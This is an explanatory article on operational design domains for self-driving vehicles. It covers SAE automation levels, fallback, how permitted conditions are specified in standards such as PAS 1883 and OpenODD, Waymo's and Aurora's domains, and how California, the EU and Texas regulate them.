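# Operational design domains for autonomous vehicles: restricting deployment to easy conditions and the economics of partial autonomy

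## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to drive. These conditions cover road type, location, speed, weather and time of day. Outside them, the system should hand over to a human, stop, or not start the trip.

Aurora, a Pittsburgh company that develops self-driving trucks, began hauling goods between Dallas and Houston without a safety driver on 1 May 2025. According to Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US*, the trucks' domain consisted of highway routes between the two cities. At first they ran only by day; night driving began in July, according to the same trade newspaper's *Aurora Begins Nighttime Autonomous Truck Service*. The domain also excluded rain. In mid-2025 the trucks monitored the weather along the route and pulled off the road when it turned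 bad, Tomorrow's World Today reported. A human trucker's licence has hardly any such limits. Its holder may drive the same load at night, in a thunderstorm or on a county road, and is mostly free to judge when conditions are too bad to go on.

Aurora has widened its domain since then. Its trucks had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* by the robotics writer Paxton (2026). They still operate within a domain, as does every other driverless vehicle in service.

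### The driving task and the levels

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a classification of driving automation that SAE, an engineers' association, prepared jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). SAE published the first version in 2014 and took most of its automation levels from the German Federal Highway Research Institute. The document defines terms and imposes no requirements.

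SAE divides driving into strategic, tactical and operational effort. Strategic effort means deciding whether, when and where to go. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, such as choosing a speed or a moment to overtake, and operational effort is the split-second correction of steering and braking. The "dynamic driving task" (or driving task) covers the tactical and operational work but not the strategic decisions. It includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. Deciding not to send a truck into an ice storm is not part of the driving task, so a restricted domain moves some of the difficulty of driving from the vehicle to whoever dispatches it.

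An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, whether or not the system is limited to an operational design domain. "Sustained" excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts only briefly and leaves the human driving. The term "automated driving system" applies only to Levels 3, 4 and 5 of SAE's six levels.

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain |
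|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Human on standby | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
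| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises constantly, because there are events the system cannot recognise or respond to. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving while it is on. The person in the driver's seat may stop supervising but has to take over when the system issues a request to intervene. SAE compares this to a fire alarm, which a person can notice without monitoring it. At Level 4 the system stops the vehicle itself if it cannot continue, so nobody has to take over and anyone on board is a passenger, even someone sitting behind a steering wheel. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in not being limited to a domain.

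A manufacturer assigns a system's SAE level according to what it intends the system to do, and SAE accepts that no set of tests could conclusively verify that level. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the human on standby, because the design gives that role to the person in that seat. A system with a higher level can also be less advanced. Driverless airport shuttles, which have run for decades on enclosed courses behind physical barriers, qualify as Level 4, but a Level 3 system for open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. An accurate description of a system therefore includes both its level and its domain, which SAE together calls a "usage specification".

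### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

Fallback is the response when the system cannot continue the driving task, either because something has failed in the system or elsewhere in the vehicle, or because the vehicle is leaving its domain. SAE treats driving and fallback as distinct functions because a system may drive well but be unable to perform the fallback itself. Level 3 systems have this limitation, and SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 first among the changes in the 2021 revision.

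SAE's examples show the difference. A Level 3 system that drives in freeway traffic jams comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle. It alerts the person in the driver's seat, who takes the wheel, steers around the wreck and drives on. The system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert to give the person time to respond. In the Level 4 example, a vehicle with no driver has a system failure while operating in a city centre. It turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons assistance.

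That parked state is a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not finish its trip. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, the vehicle may stop in its lane, pull out of traffic, or drive itself back to its depot. Stopping in a live lane of a fast road can satisfy the definition, though the shoulder is safer. During fallback, a system may also operate outside its domain for a short time. For example, a truck that meets heavy rain on the highway has to drive through some of it to reach an exit.

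Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves where there is a clear shoulder. SAE still classes them as Level 3 because a system that can make the stop most of the time still needs a human for the other times. A Level 4 system has to make the stop by itself whenever the need arises.

### The domain and the place of deployment

SAE defines the operational design domain as the operating conditions that a driving automation system, or one of its features, is specifically designed for. These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road characteristics. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by one prescribed route and only in daylight. Standards bodies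 and researchers have drawn up long taxonomies of such conditions.

A system feature has a single domain, which can include many conditions, and it works as intended only while all of them hold at once. A feature designed for highways in daylight, for example, is outside its domain on a highway at night. Conditions can also change suddenly, and SAE allows for brief interruptions. A Level 3 highway system that needs visible lane markings may cross a short stretch of faded paint by relying on its map or following the vehicle ahead. If the markings stay hidden for longer, the system has to ask the human to take over. The system itself has to determine, while driving, whether an interruption is brief or it has left its domain.

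*Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance from a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, gives two technical reasons for limiting the domain. Sensors and their software may fail to interpret the surroundings, as when a camera faces bright, low sun. The vehicle may also be unable to act reliably because water or ice has lengthened its stopping distance. A developer that cannot demonstrate safety within the conditions it first chose may have to restrict them further.

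SAE notes in a footnote that a domain may also reflect revenue potential and risk management. A taxi operator might leave out a suburb because few people there would order a ride, even though its cars could handle the area. A map of the service area does not show whether its limits were set for technical or commercial reasons, so inferring a company's technical ability from the map is risky.

The target operational domain is the set of real-world conditions that an automated driving system may experience during its deployment, according to a definition that BSI (2023), the British standards body, takes from the ISO standard on domains. Some of these conditions may lie outside the operational design domain, which covers only the conditions the developer designed the system for. A developer can choose the city or highway, but cannot control the local weather or roadworks.

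Ice is one example of the mismatch. In its *Driverless Safety Report 2025*, released shortly before its launch, Aurora acknowledged that roads can ice over and that it had not designed its system to drive on ice. Its policy was to keep the trucks parked when roads are icy. At launch, the trucks were also limited to sustained winds of 25 mph and gusts of up to 35 mph. If conditions deteriorate during a trip, the truck slows down or pulls off, and it may wait out the storm at a safe spot. When conditions are in the target operational domain but outside the operational design domain, the operator can avoid them by not dispatching the vehicle, or the vehicle can detect them and stop. Both reduce working time, and stopping also depends on the vehicle detecting the conditions soon enough.

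Level 5 would remove all or nearly all of the mismatch. SAE requires a Level 5 system to be able to drive anywhere in its region of the world, and in all road conditions, that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. A Level 5 vehicle would still pull over and wait in white-out snowstorms, on flooded roads and on glare ice. Legal and commercial boundaries do not count against it, so a system that could drive on every road in the United States but had no permission to cross into Canada could still be Level 5. No company had reached that level when the 2021 revision appeared, according to The Robot Report, and the driverless taxis and trucks in service at the end of 2026 are still Level 4 at most. SAE considers it incorrect to call a vehicle confined to one city centre "fully automated", however well it drives there.

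### Two meanings of partial autonomy

"Partial autonomy" can mean that a human still has to be at the wheel, supervising at Level 2 or standing by at Level 3. It can also mean that the system can drive without a human, but only in some conditions, like a driverless taxi that cannot leave Phoenix. SAE's official name for Level 2, "partial driving automation", covers only the first meaning. SAE notes that the division of work between human and machine is independent of the conditions in which they do it, and that its levels combine the two in a single scale for simplicity.

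The economics differ when a human is at the wheel because the operator pays that person for every hour of the trip, including the hours when the system is steering. The benefit has to come from something other than saved wages, perhaps from fewer crashes or a less tired driver, and at Level 3 perhaps from other work the person can do while the system drives. One major advantage is that the trip can continue when the easy conditions end, because the human takes over.

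Operating without a human on board eliminates the driver's wage and the need for rest, which US rules require after 11 hours of driving. Aurora (2025) estimated that adding night driving on its Dallas–Houston route more than doubled each truck's potential use. But when conditions fall outside the domain, nobody is on board to take over, and an expensive vehicle sits idle. Some labour also remains, because Level 4 fleets may rely on remote assistance, in which a person advises the vehicle without driving it, for instance by looking through its cameras and confirming that an object in the lane is an empty bag.

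A Level 4 system that covers only part of a trip falls between these arrangements. A car might drive itself on the freeway reliably enough for its owner to sleep, but the owner would still have to be in the car to drive the last few miles home. That may be valuable to a private motorist, but it is worth much less to a haulier, who has to keep a driver in the truck for the whole trip. Aurora initially addressed this by running between terminals outside dense urban areas, so that the complete driverless trip falls inside the domain. A taxi company similarly has to accept only rides that begin and end where its cars can go. If many trips include a mile or two that a system cannot drive, it may be able to handle nine-tenths of all miles but complete far fewer than nine-tenths of all trips.

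Whether a restricted system is a good business thus depends on how the hard conditions are spread. An operator can leave them out and lose little if they are concentrated in a few places and a few weeks of the year, but not if they are scattered across most trips and days. In long-haul freight, for example, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, told Tomorrow's World Today that trucks have to cope with rain because "it's raining somewhere". The business case also depends on how much of the value of driving lies in the easy conditions and what it costs to add the rest.

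## How the permitted conditions are written down

A dispatcher can't tell from a phrase like "good weather on highways" whether drizzle counts as good weather or whether a four-lane road with traffic lights counts as a highway. To turn the phrase into a specification, a developer chooses the attributes that matter, sets a measurable limit on each, and states what the domain includes and excludes. The developer also lists combinations of conditions that the domain excludes even though each condition would be acceptable alone. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) recommends starting with the map. Its 2020 guide has developers identify the road network, describe the fixed infrastructure along it, find the constraints on operating there, and then write up the result as a narrative.

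### Attributes and limits

Developers can take most of the attributes from published lists. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) arranges them in a three-branch hierarchy, which BSI published as PAS 1883. "Scenery" covers everything that doesn't move, including road types, lanes, junctions, bridges, tunnels, toll plazas and roadworks. "Environmental conditions" covers weather, airborne particles such as fog and smoke, light, and the radio and satellite connections a vehicle may depend on. "Dynamic elements" covers other traffic and the vehicle itself, including its speed. The branches divide further. For example, scenery includes the drivable area, which has a surface whose condition may be wet, icy or flooded.

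PAS 1883 informed ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), an international standard that applies mainly to Level 3 and Level 4 systems. BSI then rewrote PAS 1883 as a guide to applying the new standard. The revised version, *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), has more examples, a fuller account of the grammar, and new attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users such as cyclists.

A hierarchy lets the developer choose how much detail to give, but a general term commits the developer to everything beneath it. Under PAS 1883, a company that lists "rain" without qualification has claimed that its system can drive in a cloudburst of more than 100 mm an hour. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft of ISO 34503, contains the same rule. A developer whose system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, has to list that category specifically.

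A limit also needs a method of measurement. Rain varies within seconds and over tens of metres, so a rate in millimetres per hour means little unless the developer states the period and area over which it is averaged. A rain gauge averaging over one minute and a weather radar averaging over a square kilometre can give different figures for the same shower, and the rain falling on the vehicle may be much heavier than either. For wind, Khastgir asks for both an average speed over two to ten minutes and a gust speed, meaning the peak three-second average.

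Fog is harder to specify. Meteorologists measure visibility as the distance over which the air cuts a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. That measure is based on human eyesight, so it applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. Fog affects cameras and radars differently, and a single visibility limit better describes its effect on cameras.

Specifications can also contain errors in units. The sample specification in PAS 1883 permits curves with a "radius of curvature" of up to 1/500 m, which taken literally is two millimetres. The figure is presumably a curvature, the inverse of a radius, which would mean that bends can be no tighter than a 500-metre radius. A human reader can work this out, but software would take the number as written.

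Limits that depend on a combination of conditions need a different form of statement. Khastgir gives the sample specification both as a checklist and as text. The checklist has one row per attribute and marks motorways "yes". The text adds an exception that bars motorways in rain, which the checklist has no place for. A combined limit can also be milder than a ban. In an example from ISO, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h when it rains. The draft also allows limits on duration, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain.

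### A specification for a sunny-highway truck

The following specification is for an imaginary driverless truck that hauls trailers between two terminals in the United States. Its limits are illustrative. A real developer would derive them from tests of the truck's sensors, brakes and software.

| Attribute | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Road class | One interstate highway, its ramps, and the access road to each terminal | All other roads; work zones |
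| Lane width | 3.6 m or more | Less than 3.6 m |
| Road surface | Dry asphalt or concrete | Wet, flooded, icy or snow-covered |
| Rainfall, one-minute average | Below 0.1 mm/h | 0.1 mm/h or more |
| Visibility | 500 m or more | Less than 500 m |
| Wind, ten-minute average | Up to 10 m/s (22 mph) | Above 10 m/s |
| Wind, gusts | Up to 15 m/s (34 mph) | Above 15 m/s |
| Light | Daylight above 2,000 lux | Dusk, dawn and night |
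| Speed of the truck | Up to 65 mph | Above 65 mph |
| Other road users | All, including people on foot | None |

The specification also bars three combinations:

- visibility below 1,000 m with a speed above 45 mph
- sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon and ahead of the truck
- an empty trailer with gusts above 10 m/s

The table has no row for sunshine, although the original idea included "sunny", because the truck needs light, clear air and a dry road, all of which are possible under a grey sky. Cloud may help by reducing glare and moving shadows in the camera images. The domain includes pedestrians, although they are not supposed to be on an interstate, because drivers do get out of broken-down cars. If the specification excluded them, the truck would leave its domain whenever it passed someone changing a tyre.

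A limit borrowed from elsewhere can easily be unsuitable. The British sample, for example, sets a minimum lane width of 3.7 m, but the standard lane on an American interstate is 12 feet, or 3.66 m. Copying the British figure would have excluded nearly the whole highway.

A map and a timetable cannot fully describe even this narrow domain. Ten minutes after a shower ends, the truck meets the rainfall limit but not the surface limit, and it has to wait for the road to dry. In haze with 800 m of visibility, it is inside its domain at 45 mph but outside at 60, so it can return by slowing down. On a clear evening with the sun six degrees above the horizon, a westbound truck is outside the domain while an eastbound truck on the opposite carriageway is inside it.

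A much shorter description may be enough for quick comparisons. Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, found the ISO scheme too detailed for comparing systems on the market and reduced it to a one-line code. In their notation, the imaginary truck is roughly `4 | US | * | H | LD | v4`. This stands for Level 4, the United States, any mix of traffic, highways without construction sites, daylight and dry conditions only, and speeds below 130 km/h. Wind and temperature have no symbols, and the wind limits and low-sun rule would have to go in a final field for additional requirements.

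### Machine-readable formats

Checking thousands of test scenarios, or a year of driving logs, against a domain by hand is impractical, and software has difficulty interpreting a domain written in ordinary prose. ASAM, a non-profit association that writes standards for automotive development tools, described a language for this purpose in a concept paper and released the finished standard, OpenODD 1.0.0, in April 2025. The standard is a data model with rules for including and excluding conditions. According to ASAM (2025), developers can write a specification as a spreadsheet, in the text format YAML or in a language for describing test scenarios, and convert it between formats.

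The concept paper treats a domain much like a database query. The specification must return either true or false for any situation. In one of the two draft notations, the British exception for wet motorways is written in one line as `SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain`. Numerical limits need units, and software can check the statements for contradictions.

The language also requires the developer to choose how to treat attributes that the specification doesn't mention. They are outside the domain in restrictive mode and inside it in permissive mode. The truck table above doesn't mention bridges, so in restrictive mode the truck could not cross any bridge on the route, which would probably prevent it from completing the trip. The table doesn't mention volcanic ash either, so in permissive mode the truck could drive through falling ash as long as visibility stayed above 500 m and the road surface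 stayed dry. ASAM recommends restrictive mode as the general default, especially for narrow domains. Omissions in restrictive mode reduce the time theVEHICLE can operate, and the developer will notice them, whereas omissions in permissive mode can go unnoticed until the vehicle meets the condition.

Software can compare two domains written in the same format. ASAM calls the real conditions of a place its operational domain. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, blames the earlier lack of that term for a confusing number of others. In ASAM's example, a city describes its streets as having dense traffic at up to 60 km/h, cyclists, fog and snow, but no lorries. A vehicle's specification allows medium traffic and rain, sets a top speed of 50 km/h, and excludes cyclists, fog and snow. The vehicle is not permitted to drive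 itself in that city because of the cyclists, dense traffic, fog and snow. Its lower top speed alone would not rule it out, as long as it can cope with faster traffic around it.

In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) wrote the ISO 34503 hierarchy as a set of templates in Pkl, Apple's language for configuring software. A developer fills in a template, and Pkl checks each entry against its permitted type and range before producing an output file. When the researchers entered a speed limit of 31 into a template with a maximum of 30, Pkl rejected it and identified the line that set the maximum. The direction of travel has no default value, so the developer must choose left or right.

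Such checks catch slips but don't show whether a limit is right. The researchers' sample template accepts lane widths of 2.7 to 3.2 m and would reject the 3.6 m in the truck example, a sensible width for an interstate. Skoglund and colleagues rate their proposal as only partly meeting three of their own criteria. Pkl keeps no history of who changed a limit and why, linking back to the ISO definitions requires delicate manual translation, and checking a moving vehicle against the specification remains future work.

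### Waymo's California statement

Companies do not have to publish anything so detailed. In August 2026, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used maps and a table of about a page and a half to describe the California domain that state regulators had approved. Except for the geographic area, Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* repeats descriptions from an application approved in March 2025.

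In the first line, Waymo includes all types of roadway that a ride-hailing or delivery service can reach, and names freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways. The next line includes all speed limits, and a later one includes all times of day and night. None of these lines excludes anything, and work zones do not appear.

The weather line is the only one with an exclusion. The domain includes "all rain, fog, and other conditions", but Waymo does not currently allow driverless operation when there is "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway". Waymo does not use the British rainfall bands, under which "all rain" would include cloudbursts. The exclusion applies to snow that has settled, so a flurry that melts on the asphalt is inside the domain. Waymo does not specify what depth of snow or share of the road surface counts as "widespread" accumulation,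 so an outsider cannot tell whether a street with slush along both kerbs is inside the domain, although ISO's draft calls for objective boundaries. Waymo adds that its cars tend to slow down as fog thickens or rain gets heavier, but it gives no speeds.

The geographic line refers to a map, which is the same for driverless cars and for cars with a trained driver on board. Waymo says it completes a validation process in each new area before driverless service begins there.

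The line on "dynamic operating parameters" qualifies all the others. Waymo reserves the right to change the operating limits of some or all of its cars from time to time. It may restrict them at certain hours, around certain road features or in certain weather, and it may shrink the area they serve. When a car meets conditions outside its current parameters, the system is supposed to be able to reach a minimal risk condition. A car's limits on a given evening are therefore the parameters in force at that time, which the statement does not list.

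A car may drive only in conditions that are both in the declared domain, *D*, and permitted by the company's parameters at time *t*, *P(t)*. This overlap is written *D* ∩ *P(t)*. On a foggy night Waymo could keep every car off the freeways, and its declared domain would still include freeways, fog and night. Waymo cannot add settled snow to the domain by changing the parameters.

Writing the domain this way lets a company respond to a storm or a newly discovered fault within minutes, without rewriting the statement. But outsiders learn little about where the cars really go. Aurora published its launch limits on wind in miles per hour, whereas Waymo could hold a similar limit in its parameters without publishing it. Comparing the two documents would make Waymo's taxi look far more capable than Aurora's truck, though part of the difference is only in where each company records its restrictions.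 Waymo's statement therefore gives only an upper bound on the share of trips its cars could serve.

### Whether a list can be complete

Both detailed and broad specifications depend on a list of attributes that somebody has to think of. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, argue that such lists are unlikely ever to be complete. They started from a short list by the US road safety agency, which names road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". In their experience with autonomous vehicle projects, that last category contains a great many items, including lanes that change direction by time of day, temporary traffic rules for a hurricane evacuation, and blue stop signs.

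Koopman and Fratrik's list goes well beyond the domain in the narrow sense. Sensors may detect a steel bridge joint or a bouncing drink can as an obstacle. Funeral processions and street festivals follow their own customs, and some residents reserve parking spaces with chairs. A tanker half full of liquid handles differently from a full one. Koopman and Fratrik arrange these items along four axes: the domain, the objects and events a vehicle has to respond to, its manoeuvres, and its faults. In principle, the developer has to consider every combination and either exclude it or show that the system handles it. With only 20 items on each axis, there would be 160,000 combinations, and some may be dangerous even though the system handles each item separately.

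The two researchers count it as good news that a vehicle with a limited domain can skip many of the items. But Koopman argues, in a note introducing the paper, that drawing a boundary on a map does not restrict the problem nearly enough. An interstate between two terminals still has bridge joints, half-full tankers and the occasional evacuation.

ISO acknowledges in its draft that in practice no definition will cover everything that can occur where a vehicle is deployed. ASAM proposes relative completeness in its concept paper, meaning that the list of attributes stays open but the specification must address every attribute on it. The restrictive mode covers the rest by treating anything unlisted as outside the domain, but on the road this works only if the vehicle detects that it has met something unlisted. A truck whose designers never thought of volcanic ash, for example, may be unable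 to tell it from fog.

One reply is to derive the domain from records of real operation, and so rely less on experts' foresight. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded set of conditions as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. Around each point *i* they place a bell-shaped function, α*ᵢ*, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The score of a new set of conditions *x* combines all of these functions:

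α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α*ₙ*(*x*))

Conditions count as inside the domain if their score reaches a threshold. Suppose three recorded trips lie near the new conditions and contribute 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.82, so the conditions are inside the domain if the threshold is 0.7. The researchers set the threshold using held-back records, based on how often they are willing to exclude acceptable conditions by mistake. If a record known to be outside the domain scores too high, the procedure shrinks the function that contributes most to its score, and repeats this until all such records score low enough.

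This method can capture relationships that are awkward to write down. In the truck specification, the permitted speed drops abruptly from 65 to 45 mph at 1,000 m of visibility. With enough records, a data-derived boundary could lower the permitted speed gradually as visibility falls. Christensen and colleagues tested their method on artificial data and on a case from aviation, so its value for road vehicles is still uncertain. It also only partly answers the objection, because the records contain only the attributes that somebody chose to log. If nobody logged the position of the sun, the westbound and eastbound trucks would occupy the same point in the space, and adding more records would not separate them. Somebody also has to decide which records count as acceptable operation.

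Another reply is to state how often each condition occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) begins with a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, 86% with those numbers reversed, and 90.7% with cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany. The test results of a driving system likewise depend on the mix of conditions tested, so if a specification lists fog without its frequency, a tester cannot work out from it how many foggy cases to include.

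In Wiesbrock's method, which he demonstrates on obstacle detection for automatic trains, the modeller specifies how often each condition occurs on its own and the main dependencies, such as the effect of the season on temperature. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of combinations of conditions. This makes it easier to choose representative tests and to decide when to stop testing. A boundary between permitted and excluded conditions is still needed, so ASAM's concept paper makes probabilities an optional addition to its true-or-false rules.

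Assigning probabilities to conditions also makes it tempting to leave out the rare ones, which Koopman and Fratrik warn against. A condition that occurs once in a million miles may never come up during a test programme, but a fleet that drives two million miles a week will meet it about twice a week.

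## How permits and type approval make the domain a legal limit

A developer can change its operational design domain whenever it likes, unless a government has made the domain a condition of using the road. California does this through a permit for each company, and the European Union does it when it approves a type of vehicle. Texas, where Aurora's driverless trucks started, mostly leaves the domain to the company. The developer proposes the domain in all three places, but they differ in whether a regulator must approve it and what the developer must do to change it.

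### The application in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether automated vehicles may use public roads, and it replaced its rules in April 2026. Section 227.02(mm) of Title 13 of the state's regulations, part of the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, now defines an operational design domain. The definition follows SAE's wording closely but drops the word "geographical". The older definition, quoted in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), named geographic area, road type and speed range. The omission probably changes little, because the new definition's list is open-ended and a separate rule covers changes of area.

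To run a commercial service, a company needs a deployment permit. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, an applicant for a driverless taxi permit has to:

1. test the vehicles on public roads throughout the intended domain
2. identify the domain and certify that the vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it
3. list the common conditions they cannot handle reliably, such as bad weather, and describe how the system reacts to them
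4. submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk
5. give local authorities written notice of the domain, every public road the vehicles will use, and the days and hours of operation

California requires at least 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV has 30 business days to tell an applicant whether the application is complete, and 30 more to point out deficiencies. Article 3.8 sets no deadline of its own for the final decision, and an application with unresolved deficiencies expires after a year. The DMV can refuse the permit, but it does not define the operational design domain itself.

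If the certificate in the second step is read literally, nobody could sign it, because fallback can involve briefly driving outside the domain. The DMV accepts this elsewhere in the same article, where the permitted reactions include continuing to a safe location and making a controlled stop there. The certificate makes most sense as a promise about normal driving, with an exception for fallback.

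The company must get an amendment approved before it puts any of seven kinds of change on the road: a different SAE level, a new road type, a top speed more than 15 mph higher, a new geographic area, the removal of a listed restriction, a new vehicle model, or different days or hours. A taxi company has to support its request with an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles. The fee is $3,275, far less than the testing costs.

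### Waymo's two enlargements

Paid rides need a second approval, from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The CPUC leaves driving safety to the DMV and reviews the company's Passenger Safety Plan, which covers, for example, how riders identify the right car, how they reach a human during the trip, and what the company does if someone hostile approaches. If expanding the domain would materially affect the plan, the company files a new version, which CPUC staff can approve without a vote of the commissioners.

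Waymo has recently gone through this sequence twice, and the older rules governed the DMV's part. The dates come from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

| Step | First enlargement | Second enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| Area added | More of the San Francisco Peninsula, and San José | More of Northern and Southern California, including Sacramento and San Diego |
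| DMV approves the domain | 17 March 2025 | 21 November 2025 |
| Waymo files its plan with the CPUC | 26 March 2025 | 28 January 2026 |
| CPUC staff approve the plan | 19 May 2025 | 14 August 2026 |
| Days between the two approvals | 63 | 266 |

Waymo's filing gives 1 May 2025 as the date of the California Public Utilities Commission's first approval, but the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025) gives a later date.

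For nearly nine months, Sacramento and San Diego were inside Waymo's approved domain, but the company could not sell driverless rides there. Waymo took 68 of those 266 days to file its request. The CPUC then suspended the request for further staff review, according to its advice letter log. In May 2026, staff asked for more information on how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protects riders during major disruptions. Neither question concerned the roads, speeds or weather the cars could handle. The second enlargement also added a new vehicle, the Ojai, so it was a bigger request than the first.

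San Diego's public transport agency protested, fearing that stalled cars would block buses and trolley tracks. It wanted cities to have a say in whether the service came. Waymo (2026) replied that the CPUC had already rejected local vetoes because they would create a "patchwork of local regulations". CPUC staff agreed that the protest was out of order and pointed the agency to a separate rulemaking on general policy. A California city therefore receives notice of the domain but cannot change it. But local emergency officials can temporarily declare an area off limits during an incident, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

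### What follows when a vehicle crosses the line

A driverless car outside its domain is supposed to bring itself to a stop. Under Article 3.8, the DMV may respond by reducing the company's number of vehicles, shrinking the domain, shortening the operating hours, requiring a human on board, or suspending or revoking the permit.

These measures normally come with 30 days' notice. But the DMV can act at once in several situations, for instance if the company misrepresented safety information, deployed functions it had not disclosed, or created an "imminent hazard", which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could be finished. A company that objects can have a hearing within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force until then. To get it lifted, the company has to show the DMV that it has dealt with the cause.

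### Heavy trucks in California

California barred automated vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds from its roads until 28 April 2026, when new rules lifted the ban. The rules followed three rounds of public comment, held between April 2025 and February 2026 according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*.

The DMV treats trucks more strictly than taxis. A truck developer needs 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and 500,000 without. Each requirement is more than Aurora's driverless service had covered by June 2026, a year after its launch. The developer may drive up to 400,000 of each in other states if it supplies the reports California requires. To enlarge an approved domain, it must drive another 250,000 miles, including 50,000 in California.

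The state also sets part of the truck's domain. A driverless truck may run only on specified routes that are legal for its size and weight. It must stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, except on a direct route between places such as terminals, warehouses and fuel stations. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) notes that if a freeway is closed, an alternate route might lie outside the truck's domain, in which case the truck may have to stop. The final rules allow such a route for safety but not to keep a delivery on schedule.

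No company can yet deploy a driverless truck under the DMV's rules, because none has done the required testing. The DMV issued the first heavy-truck permits in August 2026, to Aurora and its competitor Kodiak, and both permits require a safety driver (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). By late September Kodiak was hauling produce from Fresno to Los Angeles with a driver behind the wheel (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot*, 2026). On 5 August the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, asked a court in Alameda County to repeal the rules on procedural grounds, arguing that the DMV failed to study the economic effects and did not properly weigh the risk to other road users.

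### Type approval in Europe and the UN draft

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. In the European Union, a national authority must first approve the vehicle type, and the approval is valid in every member state. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 extends this system to automated driving systems that need no human fallback.

The domain is part of what the authority approves. The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* explains that the regulation's definition includes environmental restrictions, and that an annex requires the vehicle to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre at the domain's boundary. This is the European term for bringing itself to a minimal risk condition. A California applicant has more freedom because it describes how its own system reacts, and the DMV judges whether that is good enough.

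According to The Next Web, Waymo decides what weather its cars can drive in in Denver, but in Munich, where it hopes to start in late 2027, the limit will be part of an official approval. California is more like Munich, because Waymo's permit there excludes settled snow and ice, and the company would need an amendment to remove that exclusion.

Even with a European approval, vehicles may operate only where member states allow them, and German law requires a separate approval of the operating area. The vehicles also qualify only as a small series, which limits them to 1,500 a year across the EU, according to Germany's approval authority. That is enough for a service in a few cities but not for mass production.

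A UN regulation could eventually give many more countries a common basis for approval. UN Regulation 157 already covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, but not Level 4 taxis or trucks. In January 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, for a vote in June. The draft bases approval on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and reports from vehicles in service. Under the 1958 treaty that governs such regulations, countries then have six months to object, so a text adopted in June would take effect at the very end of 2026 or in early 2027 at the earliest. The United States is not a party to that treaty, and American taxis and trucks would not need the approval.

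### Texas

When Aurora launched in May 2025, Texas required no permit. Under Senate Bill 2205, a 2017 state law, a vehicle could drive with nobody on board if it could obey traffic law, complied with federal standards, and had registration, insurance and a recording device. The law also barred cities from adding their own rules. Carrier Atlas reported that many California companies took their heavy trucks to states such as Texas because they had no legal way to run them at home.

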